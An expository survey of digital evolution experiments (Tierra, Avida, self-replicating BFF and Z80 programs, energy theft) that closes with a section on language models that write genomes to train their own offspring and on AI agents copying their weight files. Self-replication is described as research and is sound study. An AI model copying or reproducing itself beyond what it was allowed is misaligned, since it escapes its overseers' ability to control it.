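In those runs, the reward for a function never ran out, no matter how many programs performed it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues made the rewards scarce in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004). They gave each of the nine logic functions its own resource, which programs used up by performing the function. The nine resources flowed in at the same constant rate and drained away in proportion to the amount present. The more programs used a resource, the less each one got from it.

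The experiment varied only the inflow, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per time step. The population stayed at 3,000 programs of 100 instructions each, with an average of half a mutation per copy. Each newborn replaced a randomly chosen program, so different types could not shelter in separate regions, and there were no parasites. Chow and colleagues ran 25 populations at each inflow rate, all descended from a simple program that could live on a basic energy supply but could not use any of the nine resources. Because the programs reproduce asexually, the researchers defined a species as a cluster of programs with close common ancestors.

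The number of species was highest at an intermediate supply of resources and fell as resources became scarcer or more plentiful. When resources were very scarce, performing a logic function gained a program less processor time than it used, and the winning programs continued to rely on the basic supply. At intermediate levels, a program that used a neglected resource had an advantage as long as few others used it, which allowed several types to coexist. At the highest level, resources were practically unlimited, and one fast-growing specialist in simple functions took over.

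The largest number of species at the end of any run was six. In one six-species community with an inflow of 1,000 units, one species used a single resource and another used five, and each species took the largest share of at least one resource. To test whether the community was stable, the researchers switched off mutation and reintroduced each species in small numbers, and all six recovered.

Programs still competed at the highest supply of resources, because there was room for only 3,000 of them. Space was then the only thing in short supply, so all the programs faced the same limit and the fastest copier excluded the others, as Pásztor and Meszéna's argument would predict. Several types coexisted only when different resources were also scarce. If self-copying machines all needed the same processor time and nothing else, one type might well take over.

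### Copying errors change which program wins

In Tierra, evolution sometimes destroyed a population. In runs where Ray gave long and short programs equal chances, genomes grew to several hundred instructions. Two communities died out soon after the most common genome lengths rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted". The error threshold makes this plausible, because the genomes had grown to roughly ten times the ancestor's length while the mutation rate stayed the same.

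A high mutation rate can also favour a slower program. Claus Wilke and his colleagues showed this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001). They bred two strains from each of 40 ancestral digital organisms under identical conditions, except that one strain had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, they chose the 12 pairs in which the low-mutation strain had gained the largest lead in copying speed, and made the strains in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates.

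*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that the faster strain was at least 50% faster in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times as fast in two. It won every contest at low mutation rates but lost every one at high rates. In one pair, the slower strain began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copy.

A simple model explains the reversal. Suppose every mutation is either harmless or fatal. Let σ be the rate at which a program copies itself, μ the average number of mutations per copy, and α the share of mutations that are fatal. The strain then grows at the rate

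σ × e^(−αμ)

Suppose strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, but 40% of mutations are fatal to A and only 20% to B. A wins until the mutation rate μ reaches ln(1.1) / (0.4 − 0.2), or about 0.48 mutations per copy. At one mutation per copy, A's growth rate is 0.74 and B's is 0.82, so B takes over. This is called "survival of the flattest" because the winning strain's fitness drops less steeply as mutations accumulate. In the same model, a strain that copies itself a tenth as fast as its rival could win only above 2.3 mutations per copy, even if every mutation were harmless to it and fatal to its rival.

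Wilke and Adami did not know exactly what made the slower programs robust. Extra filler code wasn't necessary, since robustness also evolved in genomes of fixed length. They suspected the programs had become more redundant and had lost some highly optimised functions.

In those contests the experimenters set the mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied what rate would evolve if programs could inherit different ones. They first ran Avida at 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 populations at each rate and about 15,000 generations per run. The final populations were fittest at about 4.64 mutations per genome. At that surprisingly high rate, only about one offspring in 100 would be an exact copy.

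They then let the mutation rate mutate, starting some populations well below the best rate and others above it. Both groups ended far below it, and their final fitness was orders of magnitude lower than at the best fixed rate. In the populations that started above 4.64, selection pushed the rate down past the best value. The result held when they changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions, the stability of the environment and the way mutation rates could change.

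In direct contests, programs that never mutated drove out otherwise identical programs with the best long-term mutation rate in all 50 trials, each time in fewer than 40 generations. A program that copies itself accurately has fewer damaged offspring right away, while the benefits of mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear, and by then the lineage that would have benefited is extinct.

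Clune and colleagues suspected that the problem was caused by fitness valleys, where a lineage must pass through harmful changes before it reaches a better design. Lenski's EQU lineage crossed one when it lost NAND. Clune's team tested the idea in a simplified version of Avida that let them control the valley's width. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose, but populations evolved lower rates.

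These experiments suggest that if a self-copying program could influence its own copying accuracy, its descendants might copy themselves more accurately and lose the variation they needed to improve.

### Who sets the rules

Both systems start with a replicator that people wrote, although later experiments have produced replicators from random code. Both also supply equipment that the programs cannot make. When a Tierran program divides, for example, the simulator gives the newborn a processor. On the five questions they compare as follows:

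| Question | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| What does it copy? | The whole program, using its own or a neighbour's copying code | The whole program, using its own copying code |
| Where does variation come from? | Bit flips, faulty execution and parasites that shuffle code | Changed, inserted and deleted instructions |
| What is scarce? | Memory and processor time | Room in the population and processor time, and in some experiments the rewarded resources |
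| What decides which copies persist? | Copying speed, errors and neighbours, under Ray's rules for turns and deletion | Copying speed and the functions that researchers chose to reward |
| Does adaptation accumulate? | Yes, through several rounds of exploitation and defence | Yes, up to the hardest rewarded function in 23 of 50 populations |

People don't select individual parents in either system, but they do influence the direction of evolution. Ray's slicer setting determined whether short or long programs had an advantage. Avida's researchers had more control because they chose which computations to reward. In Tierra, the programs have more influence over which traits are an advantage, because a parasite changes what its hosts need to do to survive.

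### Does the novelty run out?

Ray considered a system alive if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, and he believed that Tierra qualified. The main objection to digital evolution is that it produces a burst of novelty and then levels off. When Avida's list of rewards is fixed, programs can run out of new functions that earn a reward. The lineage that Lenski and his colleagues traced performed all nine rewarded functions by step 306 of 344. In the experiments on resource supply, the number of species also approached a plateau, even though new species sometimes replaced old ones.

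Tierra has no such list, so its record is a better test. One run of 2.56 billion instructions produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, of which 367 reached a population of at least five. But a new length may not be a new adaptation. Russell Standish measured the information content of Tierran programs in 2003 and found no growth in complexity. In 1997, Mark Bedau and his colleagues compared the evolutionary activity of artificial systems with that of the biosphere and concluded that systems like Tierra lack the open-ended pattern of natural evolution. They based this on Evita, a similar system with little interaction between programs and no parasites, so their result is weaker evidence about Tierra, where parasites drove much of the novelty.

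Ray argued that novelty would continue because organisms are part of one another's environment. Each new way of exploiting others creates an opportunity for defence, and the cycle has no obvious end. Tierra went through several such rounds, which partly supports his argument, but the hyper-parasites ended the contest with ordinary parasites by driving them extinct.

It is also hard to tell a permanent halt from a long pause. In Ray's size-neutral runs, programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Someone who had stopped the slowest run after a billion instructions would have concluded that it had levelled off. The communities of longer programs then alternated between stable and chaotic periods without a further shift of the same kind,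 and two of them died out.

Perhaps these worlds were too small, since Tierra's soup held only a few hundred programs at a time. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on maps with over a million squares. A small neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights controls each agent. The agents have no assigned goal and do not learn during their lives. They must gather water, energy and "biomass", a material whose total amount never changes. An agent with enough biomass can produce a child whose network is a randomly altered copy of its own.

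Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland to collect resources. Agents with vision became better at finding food and at attacking other agents, whose resources they could then eat. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds, and some appeared only when the map and population were large enough. This supports the idea that small simulations underestimate what evolution without a set goal can produce.

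It is much weaker evidence that novelty would continue indefinitely. Most runs lasted two million steps, and the researchers compared the behaviours that evolved at different scales but didn't examine whether new kinds kept appearing. The agents also have less freedom to change than Tierra's programs. Mutation can alter the weights in an agent's network but can't enlarge the network or add an action to the fixed list, which already includes attacking and reproducing. The simulator does the copying, so no agent could evolve a new way to reproduce or take over another's copying routine, as Tierra's parasites did.

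## Self-replicating programs that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote, so neither explains how a first replicator could arise. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random bytes instead. They gave the programs no goal and no built-in command for reproducing, yet in many runs self-copying programs appeared and took over.

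*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search before the 2024 experiments. Such a search can find a complete replicator only by luck. In the 2024 experiments, programs can also rewrite one another, which is another way replicators might arise.

### From random bytes to a takeover

Most of the experiments use BFF, which the researchers adapted from a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Each program is a string of 64 bytes. A byte can take 256 values, only ten of which are instructions. Four instructions move two pointers along the string, two raise or lower a byte by one, two copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and two form a loop. Almost all the other values do nothing.

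A "soup" holds 131,072 programs, all random at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. The simulator pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte until the program ends or reaches a limit of 8,192 characters read.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and puts both halves back in the soup, including any changes they made to themselves or each other.

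By default, the simulator also mutates bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%. The number of programs never changes, so a program can reproduce only by overwriting its partner. If S is a replicator and F is any other program, a successful encounter is

S + F → 2S

If the replicator comes second in the pair, F's code runs first and may destroy it. One replicator from these runs is a short loop that copies a byte, moves one pointer forwards and the other backwards, and repeats. The copy is reversed but still works because the code is a palindrome.

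In 2024 the researchers had no direct test for a replicator, so they looked for its effect on the soup. Their measure, "high-order entropy", is the information per byte calculated from byte frequencies alone, minus the bits per byte left after compression. Random bytes carry 8 bits each and no compressor can shorten them, so the measure is close to zero. If copies of one program fill the soup, and that program uses 16 byte values equally often, the frequencies give 4 bits per byte. But the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 4.

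They also gave every byte a label that travels with it when a program copies it. A soup starts with about 8.4 million labels. The number of different labels settles at about three million unless replicators take over, in which case a few labels dominate the soup. In one run, they traced the labels back to a first replicator that formed at about round 2,354. This replicator could not tolerate zero bytes, which then spread through the soup before a different family of replicators took over.

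Out of 1,000 runs, 40% had a takeover within 16,000 rounds, and a few had one almost immediately.

### How much of this is mutation?

The researchers ran 1,000 soups under each of four conditions to find out what produced the replicators:

| Starting soup | Mutation | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random | No, and the pairings follow a fixed pattern | 16,000 | about 50% |
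| Random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random plus one handwritten replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The short runs are long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, so such replicators must be rare. Even a working replicator usually fails to take over when it begins as a single copy, as the Moran model would suggest. Takeovers were at least as common without mutation, so the researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

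Two members of the team have since helped to revise that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test for replicators. It runs a candidate next to random bytes, then runs the offspring next to fresh random bytes, for five generations in several parallel lines. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes persist, the candidate counts as a replicator. The test also detects replicators that die out before they spread.

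They then counted how many programs each method goes through, on average, before it produces a replicator:

| Method | Programs per replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs and rewrite each other | 5 million |
| Fresh random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random programs, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Mutation of 1% of bytes per round, all values equally likely | 440 million |
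| Mutation of 1% of bytes per round, half the new bytes instructions | 4.1 million |

Mutation alone can therefore find a first replicator about as quickly as interaction does if the mutations favour instructions. With an even mix of byte values, mutation needs almost 90 times as many programs. Interaction seems to help partly by improving the mix of bytes. When the researchers made new random programs from the bytes that BFF programs write shortly before a takeover, they found a replicator every 1.7 million programs.

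The 2024 experiments showed that replicators can arise without mutation, but the conclusion that interaction is an unusually good way to find them was wrong. Interaction is still necessary for replicators to take over, because a program that never interacts with another cannot leave copies. Natural selection between replicators can begin only once they spread.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single instruction can copy itself, almost every soup had a takeover within 1,000 rounds. Replicators also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, although a handwritten replicator spread readily once the researchers added it. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes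 had to have exact values, only about one random 25-byte string in 10⁶⁰ would match.

### Energy, and an instruction for stealing it

Programs in these soups compete for room, and in a more recent experiment they also compete for energy. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, start with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in Z80 code. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and shares a 64-byte memory with a partner. Each has its own simulated processor, which starts at that program's first byte.

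Each instruction uses one unit of energy. The chance that a program executes the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 200 units executes about twice as many instructions as a partner with 100. Unused energy carries over to later rounds, up to 255 units.

The researchers added a few instructions to the Z80's usual set. Some let a program read its own energy level and its partner's, and another lets it steal. The stealing instruction takes energy from the partner but delivers only 80% of it to the thief, and the rest disappears. Suppose that copying takes 11 instructions and a theft removes 16 units, of which the thief gains 12.8. A program's energy then changes as follows in one encounter:

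| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 16 = −3 |
| **Program steals** | 24 − 11 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 24 − 11 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

Stealing gains a program 12.8 units of energy whatever its partner does, but it lowers the pair's total, from 26 units if neither steals to 22.8 if one does and 19.6 if both do. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. If energy translated directly into offspring, thieves should take over, because even a program that meets a thief does better by stealing too. In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, two Hawks do so badly against each other that Doves survive.

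Over six million rounds, programs evolved the ability to copy themselves and seldom used the stealing instruction, even though they met random partners and could not remember earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues call this cooperation, but only in the sense that the programs rarely steal, since they still reproduce by overwriting one another.

### Why theft pays once but not repeatedly

A program in this system reproduces only if it copies its code over its partner before the partner stops it. Instructions that steal energy do not copy code, so extra energy alone does not produce offspring.

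Jha and colleagues logged an encounter in which a program that did not steal defeated a thief by overwriting its code. The program began with 200 units and the thief with 157. The thief stole twice and pulled ahead, 178 to 165, but by then the other program had overwritten the thief's first instruction. When the thief's loop returned to that point, the altered code sent its processor to a halt instruction, and the other program copied all 32 of its own bytes over the thief.

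That copy used 32 units, so the 11 steps in the payoff table are a best case, and a program may need saved units to reproduce. Saved units also give it more turns in later encounters. By the table's figures, a program that starts with 24 units reaches the maximum of 255 in 18 rounds if neither it nor the programs it meets steal, and in 24 rounds if they all do.

The table also assumes one theft per encounter, but a program can steal many times. Suppose a thief steals 16 units of energy at each of 11 copying steps. Each step uses one unit of the pair's energy for the instruction and wastes another 3.2, for a total of 46.2 units over all 11 steps. The pair receives 48 units, so the thief can just finish its copy. If it stole 17 units each time, the pair would run out of energy first. Jha and colleagues call this the starvation limit.

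### Is it the waste that holds thieves back?

An invasion test at first seems to support the starvation limit. The researchers turned off mutation and started with a soup of random programs in which 1% were working replicators. They separately placed the stealing instruction in 1% of the programs. Thieves stayed below 20% of the population, and there was much less stealing when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. The calculated limit lies between those values.

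A second experiment fits the explanation much less well. Jha and colleagues varied both the size of a theft, from 4 to 64 units, and the share that the thief keeps. They also shortened the stealing instruction from two bytes to one, so that it would arise more easily and mutation would break it less often. If thieves steal at every copying step and have no savings, the starvation limit depends heavily on how much energy is wasted, but the share of thieves hardly changed:

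| Share of the stolen energy that the thief keeps | Calculated starvation limit (units per theft) | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 75% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 67 | 20% |

Starvation may stop some thieves, but it can't be the main reason that most programs don't steal. Thieves were about equally common when they kept 95%, where none of the tested thefts was large enough to starve a pair, and when they kept only 25%, where all but the smallest were. Their numbers also didn't fall steadily as thefts grew. Thieves made up 31% of the population at 16 units, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64.

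Jha and colleagues think the timing of reproduction matters too. They tested this in a simpler model of 1,000 agents that either steal energy or do not. When two agents meet, the one with more energy is more likely to overwrite the other. If the model compares their energy after the theft, the stolen energy immediately helps the thief reproduce, and thieves take over even though theft is wasteful. If the model compares their energy before the theft, non-thieves take over. When agents could inherit different timings, non-thieves won as long as two thieves gained no energy from meeting each other, and many non-thieves survived even when two thieves did gain energy. There is only indirect evidence that the Z80 programs evolved similar timing.

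The researchers did not test theft without waste, so nobody knows whether the result would hold in that case. In one variant of the experiment, programs holding more than 128 units of energy received no free energy, and the richer program always ran first. Restraint failed in this variant when each theft was fixed at 16 units, and stealing spread through a large part of the population. The finding therefore depends on the rules for energy and turns, and it may also depend on theft wasting some energy.

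### Does scarcity favour theft or restraint?

The main runs all used an income of 24 units, so they do not show how theft changes as energy becomes scarcer. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) addresses this more directly with a mathematical model. In the model, the population has a fixed size, and each individual holds either one unit of a resource or none and divides when it receives a second. Thieves attack others at random, but only while they hold a unit, which they risk losing in the attack.

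Thieves take over when resources are plentiful. Non-thieves never take over completely, but they survive alongside thieves when resources are scarce enough, because few thieves then have the unit they need to attack. If a thief loses its unit in half of its attacks, non-thieves survive once thieves attack about 7.6 times as often as the environment supplies an individual with a unit.

The effect of a shortage depends on whether it makes each individual poorer. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) describes an earlier model in which a smaller supply supported fewer individuals but left the proportion of thieves unchanged. Thieves did not always win, because victims of too many thefts had little left to steal. As thieves multiplied, the average gain from a theft fell until it only matched the resources used to steal.

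The results of both models support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that restraint can survive without memory, recognition or fixed neighbours. But they don't show that scarcity generally makes replicators peaceful, and Tierra's parasites evolved even though memory and processor time were scarce.

### Neighbours, uneven supply and earned energy

Jha and colleagues also placed programs on a grid where each could meet only its four nearest neighbours. Stealing was rare both on the grid and in the mixed population when income was the same everywhere. The programs on the grid evolved more complex code and were more alike, probably because copies stayed near each other.

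Location mattered more when some places supplied more energy than others. In mixed populations, programs stayed simple and had little energy. On the grid, efficient replicators arose in energy-rich areas and later spread to poorer ones, so a lineage could improve before it had to survive on less energy.

In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, and otherwise had to earn it by doing sums. A program could add a fixed number to its own input, or do a joint task that also required its partner's input. If both solved the joint task, they earned 144 units each, and if both worked alone, they earned 120 each. If only one worked alone, it earned 168 and its partner earned 48. As before, a program earned more by working alone whatever its partner did, but programs mostly evolved to do the joint task. They solved fewer tasks of either kind when more free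 energy was available.

The joint task was easy to coordinate, however, because each program could read its partner's input. When programs had to evolve a way to share their inputs, joint solutions became much rarer. A 32-byte program has little room for communication, or for a rule such as stealing only from rich partners. This makes it risky to apply the results to larger systems, including the language-model agents that researchers have tested under simulated shortages.

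### Do the programs keep improving?

In both kinds of soup, a replicator copies its own code into its partner's space, though it may leave some of the partner's unused bytes in place. Variation comes from mutation and from programs that damage or partly overwrite each other. Space is always scarce, and so is energy in the later experiments. Nobody selects which programs survive, but people do set the rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter that executes the BFF programs is fixed. The programs need it to run and cannot evolve a different one.

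There is good evidence that adaptation builds on earlier adaptation, at least for a while. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte Z80 programs and divided them among 32 regions, each with its own formula to calculate. A program that gave correct answers was more likely to run with a partner, but it still had to evolve a way to copy itself.

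The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. They were later replaced by replicators with a block-copying instruction, which needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest to calculate. The new replicators also survived mutation better and took over even without tasks, though more slowly. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, another compact copying method evolved, but it reliably took over only if there were tasks to solve.

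Programs solved the harder formulas only when regions occasionally exchanged material. Populations that each worked on a single formula solved at most 15 of the 32 formulas, even though each population was 32 times as large as a region. When 5% of pairings were drawn from the whole population, solutions to simpler formulas could spread and become starting points for harder ones, much as simpler logic functions led to EQU in Avida.

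Populations solved more of the hard formulas when the researchers replaced the programs' own evolved reproduction with automatic, exact copying, because programs no longer had to use any bytes for reproduction. The 32-byte limit also caps how complex a solution can become, so these experiments cannot show whether improvement would continue in programs that could grow.

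## Language models that build their own offspring

Programs of 32 or 64 bytes have little room for anything besides copying. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can do far more, but it is harder to reproduce in a way that allows evolution. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies digital evolution at Dalarna University in Sweden and at Michigan State University, compared several ways a model might reproduce this way.

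Hintze's experiments are the most direct test so far of whether language models can evolve. He reported them in a single-author preprint in November 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply or a replication yet. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed its work. He plans to release the code once a journal accepts the paper, but the preprint includes the starting programs in full.

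### Why exact copying ends evolution

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored as a file, so the simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file and start a second instance. AI agents have already done this in tests.

A computer copies files exactly, so a model that replicates by copying its own file produces identical offspring. If several different models copied themselves, the fastest could still displace the rest, but improvement would then stop. Hintze therefore treats file copying as replication without evolution. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes the same problem in earlier neural programs that copied themselves. In that study, each program had to leave two mutated offspring instead of one exact copy, and copying became faster over the generations.

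Hintze considers five ways for a language model to reproduce:

| Method | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | All the weights | None | A file copy |
| Train a new model from a genome | A text containing the training program | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| Copy the weights and mutate them | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
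| Teach a child | The genome text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days of computing |
| Copy the weights, then fine-tune the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run |

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further. Hintze did not test that method, and he took plain file copying from earlier work.

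### A genome that trains its successor

A language model normally cannot read its own weights. Hintze therefore used von Neumann's scheme, in which a machine's description serves both as instructions and as something to copy. Here the description is a short Python program, the genome. Each generation has two stages:

1. In development, the environment, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the genome. The genome writes a training program. That program trains a new network, starting from random weights, to continue the phrase "Let there be life!" with the text of the genome.
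2. In expression, the box gives the new model this phrase, and the model writes out the genome one byte at a time. The result is the offspring's genome, which the box then runs.

For each byte, the model assigns probabilities to 257 options, the 256 byte values and an end marker, and the box picks one at random with those probabilities. Even a well-trained model gives wrong bytes a small probability. If the box picks a wrong byte, that error is a mutation. A model that has memorised its genome better copies it with fewer errors on average.

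The box supplies Python, the software for training networks and the random choice of bytes. It doesn't inspect genomes or decide how to change them, whereas in an ordinary genetic algorithm an outside program does the copying and mutating. The box also blocks each organism's network access and hides other organisms' files from it, so an offspring can't copy its parent's weights.

The first genome is 1,791 bytes long and builds a network with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each model. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies, which implies about one wrong byte in 5,000. None of the inexact copies could reproduce. In one, the model had garbled the name of the file for saving the new network, so the box couldn't find the file. Thomas Ray had designed Tierra's language to avoid this fragility, but Python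 has no such protection.

To check that mutations could be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores when it runs a program. One model miscopied "ever" as "evs." in a comment. All 20 of the mutant's offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

### Which models can write a working genome

Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome. Hintze then gave 34 models a prompt that described what the box does and asked for a genome. He counted an attempt as a success only if the offspring could also reproduce.

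| Group | Models tried | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | 5: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Laguna S 2.1, Nemotron 3.5 Super |
| Open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights | 7 | 2: Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Models with up to 30 billion weights, compressed to run locally | 18 | 0 |

Only two of the four unsuccessful flagship models tried and failed. Another was unavailable, and the provider's content filter blocked the request to the fourth, Opus 5.5. The filter had not stopped Opus 5.5 from writing genomes when Hintze used it as a coding assistant.

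Failing this test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Each flagship and open-weight model had one conversation with at most five attempts, and Qwen3.8 27B failed although Qwen3.6 27B, an earlier version of the same size, succeeded.

Two of the successful genomes also contain a device that almost eliminates mutation. A model calculates a score for each possible byte, and the box turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol's genome multiplies the scores by 16 first. Its training program has a target probability of at least 97.5% for every correct byte before the multiplication, or odds of about 39 to 1. Multiplying the scores by 16 raises the odds to the 16th power, or roughly 10²⁵ to 1. A replicator that reaches this target would practically never make an error, so it would have almost no variation to evolve with. Multiplying the scores is therefore a second way for an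 organism to change its mutation rate in this system, although Hintze describes better memorisation as the only one.

### Selection under a compute budget

The first genome already copied itself well, and almost any change to its code was fatal, so Hintze had a deliberately poor replicator built to study improvement. It is 2,750 bytes long and has 48 comment lines that act as genes. Each gene changes a number by a small amount, and the totals determine settings such as the network's width and its learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights. The program skips any gene it cannot read, so a damaged gene shifts a setting slightly without breaking the program. The starting learning rate was so low that only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies.

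The limiting resource was computation. Each of 100 organisms received the same budget *B* of 40 TFLOP (one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations). Training its own network used an amount *C*, and each offspring cost a fixed amount *R* of 1 TFLOP. The number of offspring was therefore

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

Training the ancestor's network took 15.6 TFLOP, which left enough compute for (40 − 15.6) / 1 = 24.4, or 24 offspring. The box pooled all offspring, including sterile ones, and drew 100 at random for the next generation.

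At 5.5% copy fidelity, 24 offspring include on average only 1.3 exact copies, so the ancestor barely replaced itself. It was close to the error threshold. Most places in the early generations went to offspring that could not reproduce, and in generations 1 to 3 only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. Two mutations then rescued the population:

| Organism | Effect of the new mutation | Training cost (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies |
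|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| Mutant in generation 2 | Slightly wider network, longer training allowed | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| Its descendant in generation 3 | Higher learning rate, stricter training target | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Each mutation deleted the line break between two genes, making both genes unreadable. The first made training take more resources, so the mutant had fewer offspring than the ancestor, but six times as many were exact copies. By generation 16, average copy fidelity had risen to 92%, and all 88 viable organisms descended from the ancestor through these two mutations.

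This is good evidence that selection can act on errors a language model makes while copying its genome, because accurate copiers left more viable descendants even though the box never measured accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that such a population would keep improving. Hintze reports one population under this rule. He had deliberately made its ancestor easy to improve, and both important mutations had appeared by generation 3.

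An earlier population with the same ancestor died out. Hintze had chosen its parents in proportion to 1/*C* (the speed rule), so all that mattered was how little an organism trained, not whether its offspring could reproduce. A mutant with ruined genes hardly trained its network, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18. Under the budget rule, even an organism whose training uses none of the budget can have no more than 40 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24. The speed rule had no such limit, so a sterile type could take almost every place.

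### A controller that improved and a story that decayed

Following whole populations for hundreds of generations would have cost too much, so Hintze next followed single lineages. At each step the box compared several offspring and continued with the best one, even if it was worse than its parent. This resembles breeding more than competition in an open population, but it allows a long record of the changes.

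One lineage carried a controller for a simple game in which blocks fall diagonally towards an agent that must catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so a single reading can't always distinguish small blocks from large ones. It also has two bits of memory. The controller is a line of 64 letters that specifies a move and a new memory state for every combination of sensor readings and memory. The starting controller got 47.5% of the game's 80 trials right, and the best possible controller without memory would get 77.5% right.

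The lineage passed the memoryless limit within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. The evolved controller used its memory. When Hintze held the memory at a single value, the controller's score fell to 50%.

Progress was this fast because the genome concentrated its mutations in the controller. Its training program trained the network on eight versions of the genome at once, in which each controller letter had about a 1 in 16 chance of being replaced by a random one. The network's predictions became uncertain for those letters and confident for everything else. An offspring therefore differed from its parent in about 4 of the 64 controller letters. On average, 16 of an organism's 20 offspring were identical to it everywhere else. Some disease-causing bacteria similarly have a few highly mutable regions in an otherwise stable genome.

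When Hintze used an ordinary program to mutate the same table of letters, the controller improved about as quickly, so the language model did not make the search more intelligent. The experiment still shows that a self-replicating language model can pass on a trait and adapt it.

Two other lineages carried content that had no effect on which offspring the box selected. One contained an abridged version of *Moxon's Master*, a story by Ambrose Bierce about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and some letters from words such as "answer", and deletions shortened it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The other lineage contained 100 facts written as questions and answers, and its ancestor could answer all 100 questions. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions.

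In the story's lineage, the box did select for accurate and efficient copying. The compute needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026. Part of this reduction came from losing the attention layer, which a language model uses to relate different parts of a text to each other. Reciting a single text requires only a record of which byte belongs in which position, but losing the layer removed much of what makes a language model useful for anything else.

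Parts of the replicator itself also decayed when they did not affect selection. In the controller's lineage, a mutation at step 2 doubled the compute needed for training from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, and it persisted because selection in the box did not take compute into account. After another mutation at step 97, the genome could no longer introduce three of the twelve letters that controllers use.

Hintze warns that someone could select a small replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The experiment only weakly supports this. The block game rewards partial success, since a controller can improve on its parent by handling one more trial, but many break-ins may not. In Avida, the hardest logic function never evolved when simpler functions earned no reward. A person running such a search would also gain little from making the programs replicate themselves, because the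 ordinary evolutionary program did equally well in the block game.

### When the weights are the genome

Retraining a network in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried the reverse arrangement, in which offspring inherit the weights directly and the text is only the phenotype. A small network with 10,761 weights writes out a program. When the box runs it, the program loads the network's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. The text also contains a controller for the block game. Each additional correct trial multiplied an organism's expected number of offspring by 1.2, so five more correct trials multiplied it by about 2.5.

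Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50% of the trials correctly.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average changes per copy | Average score at the end | Highest score of any population |
|---|---|---|---|
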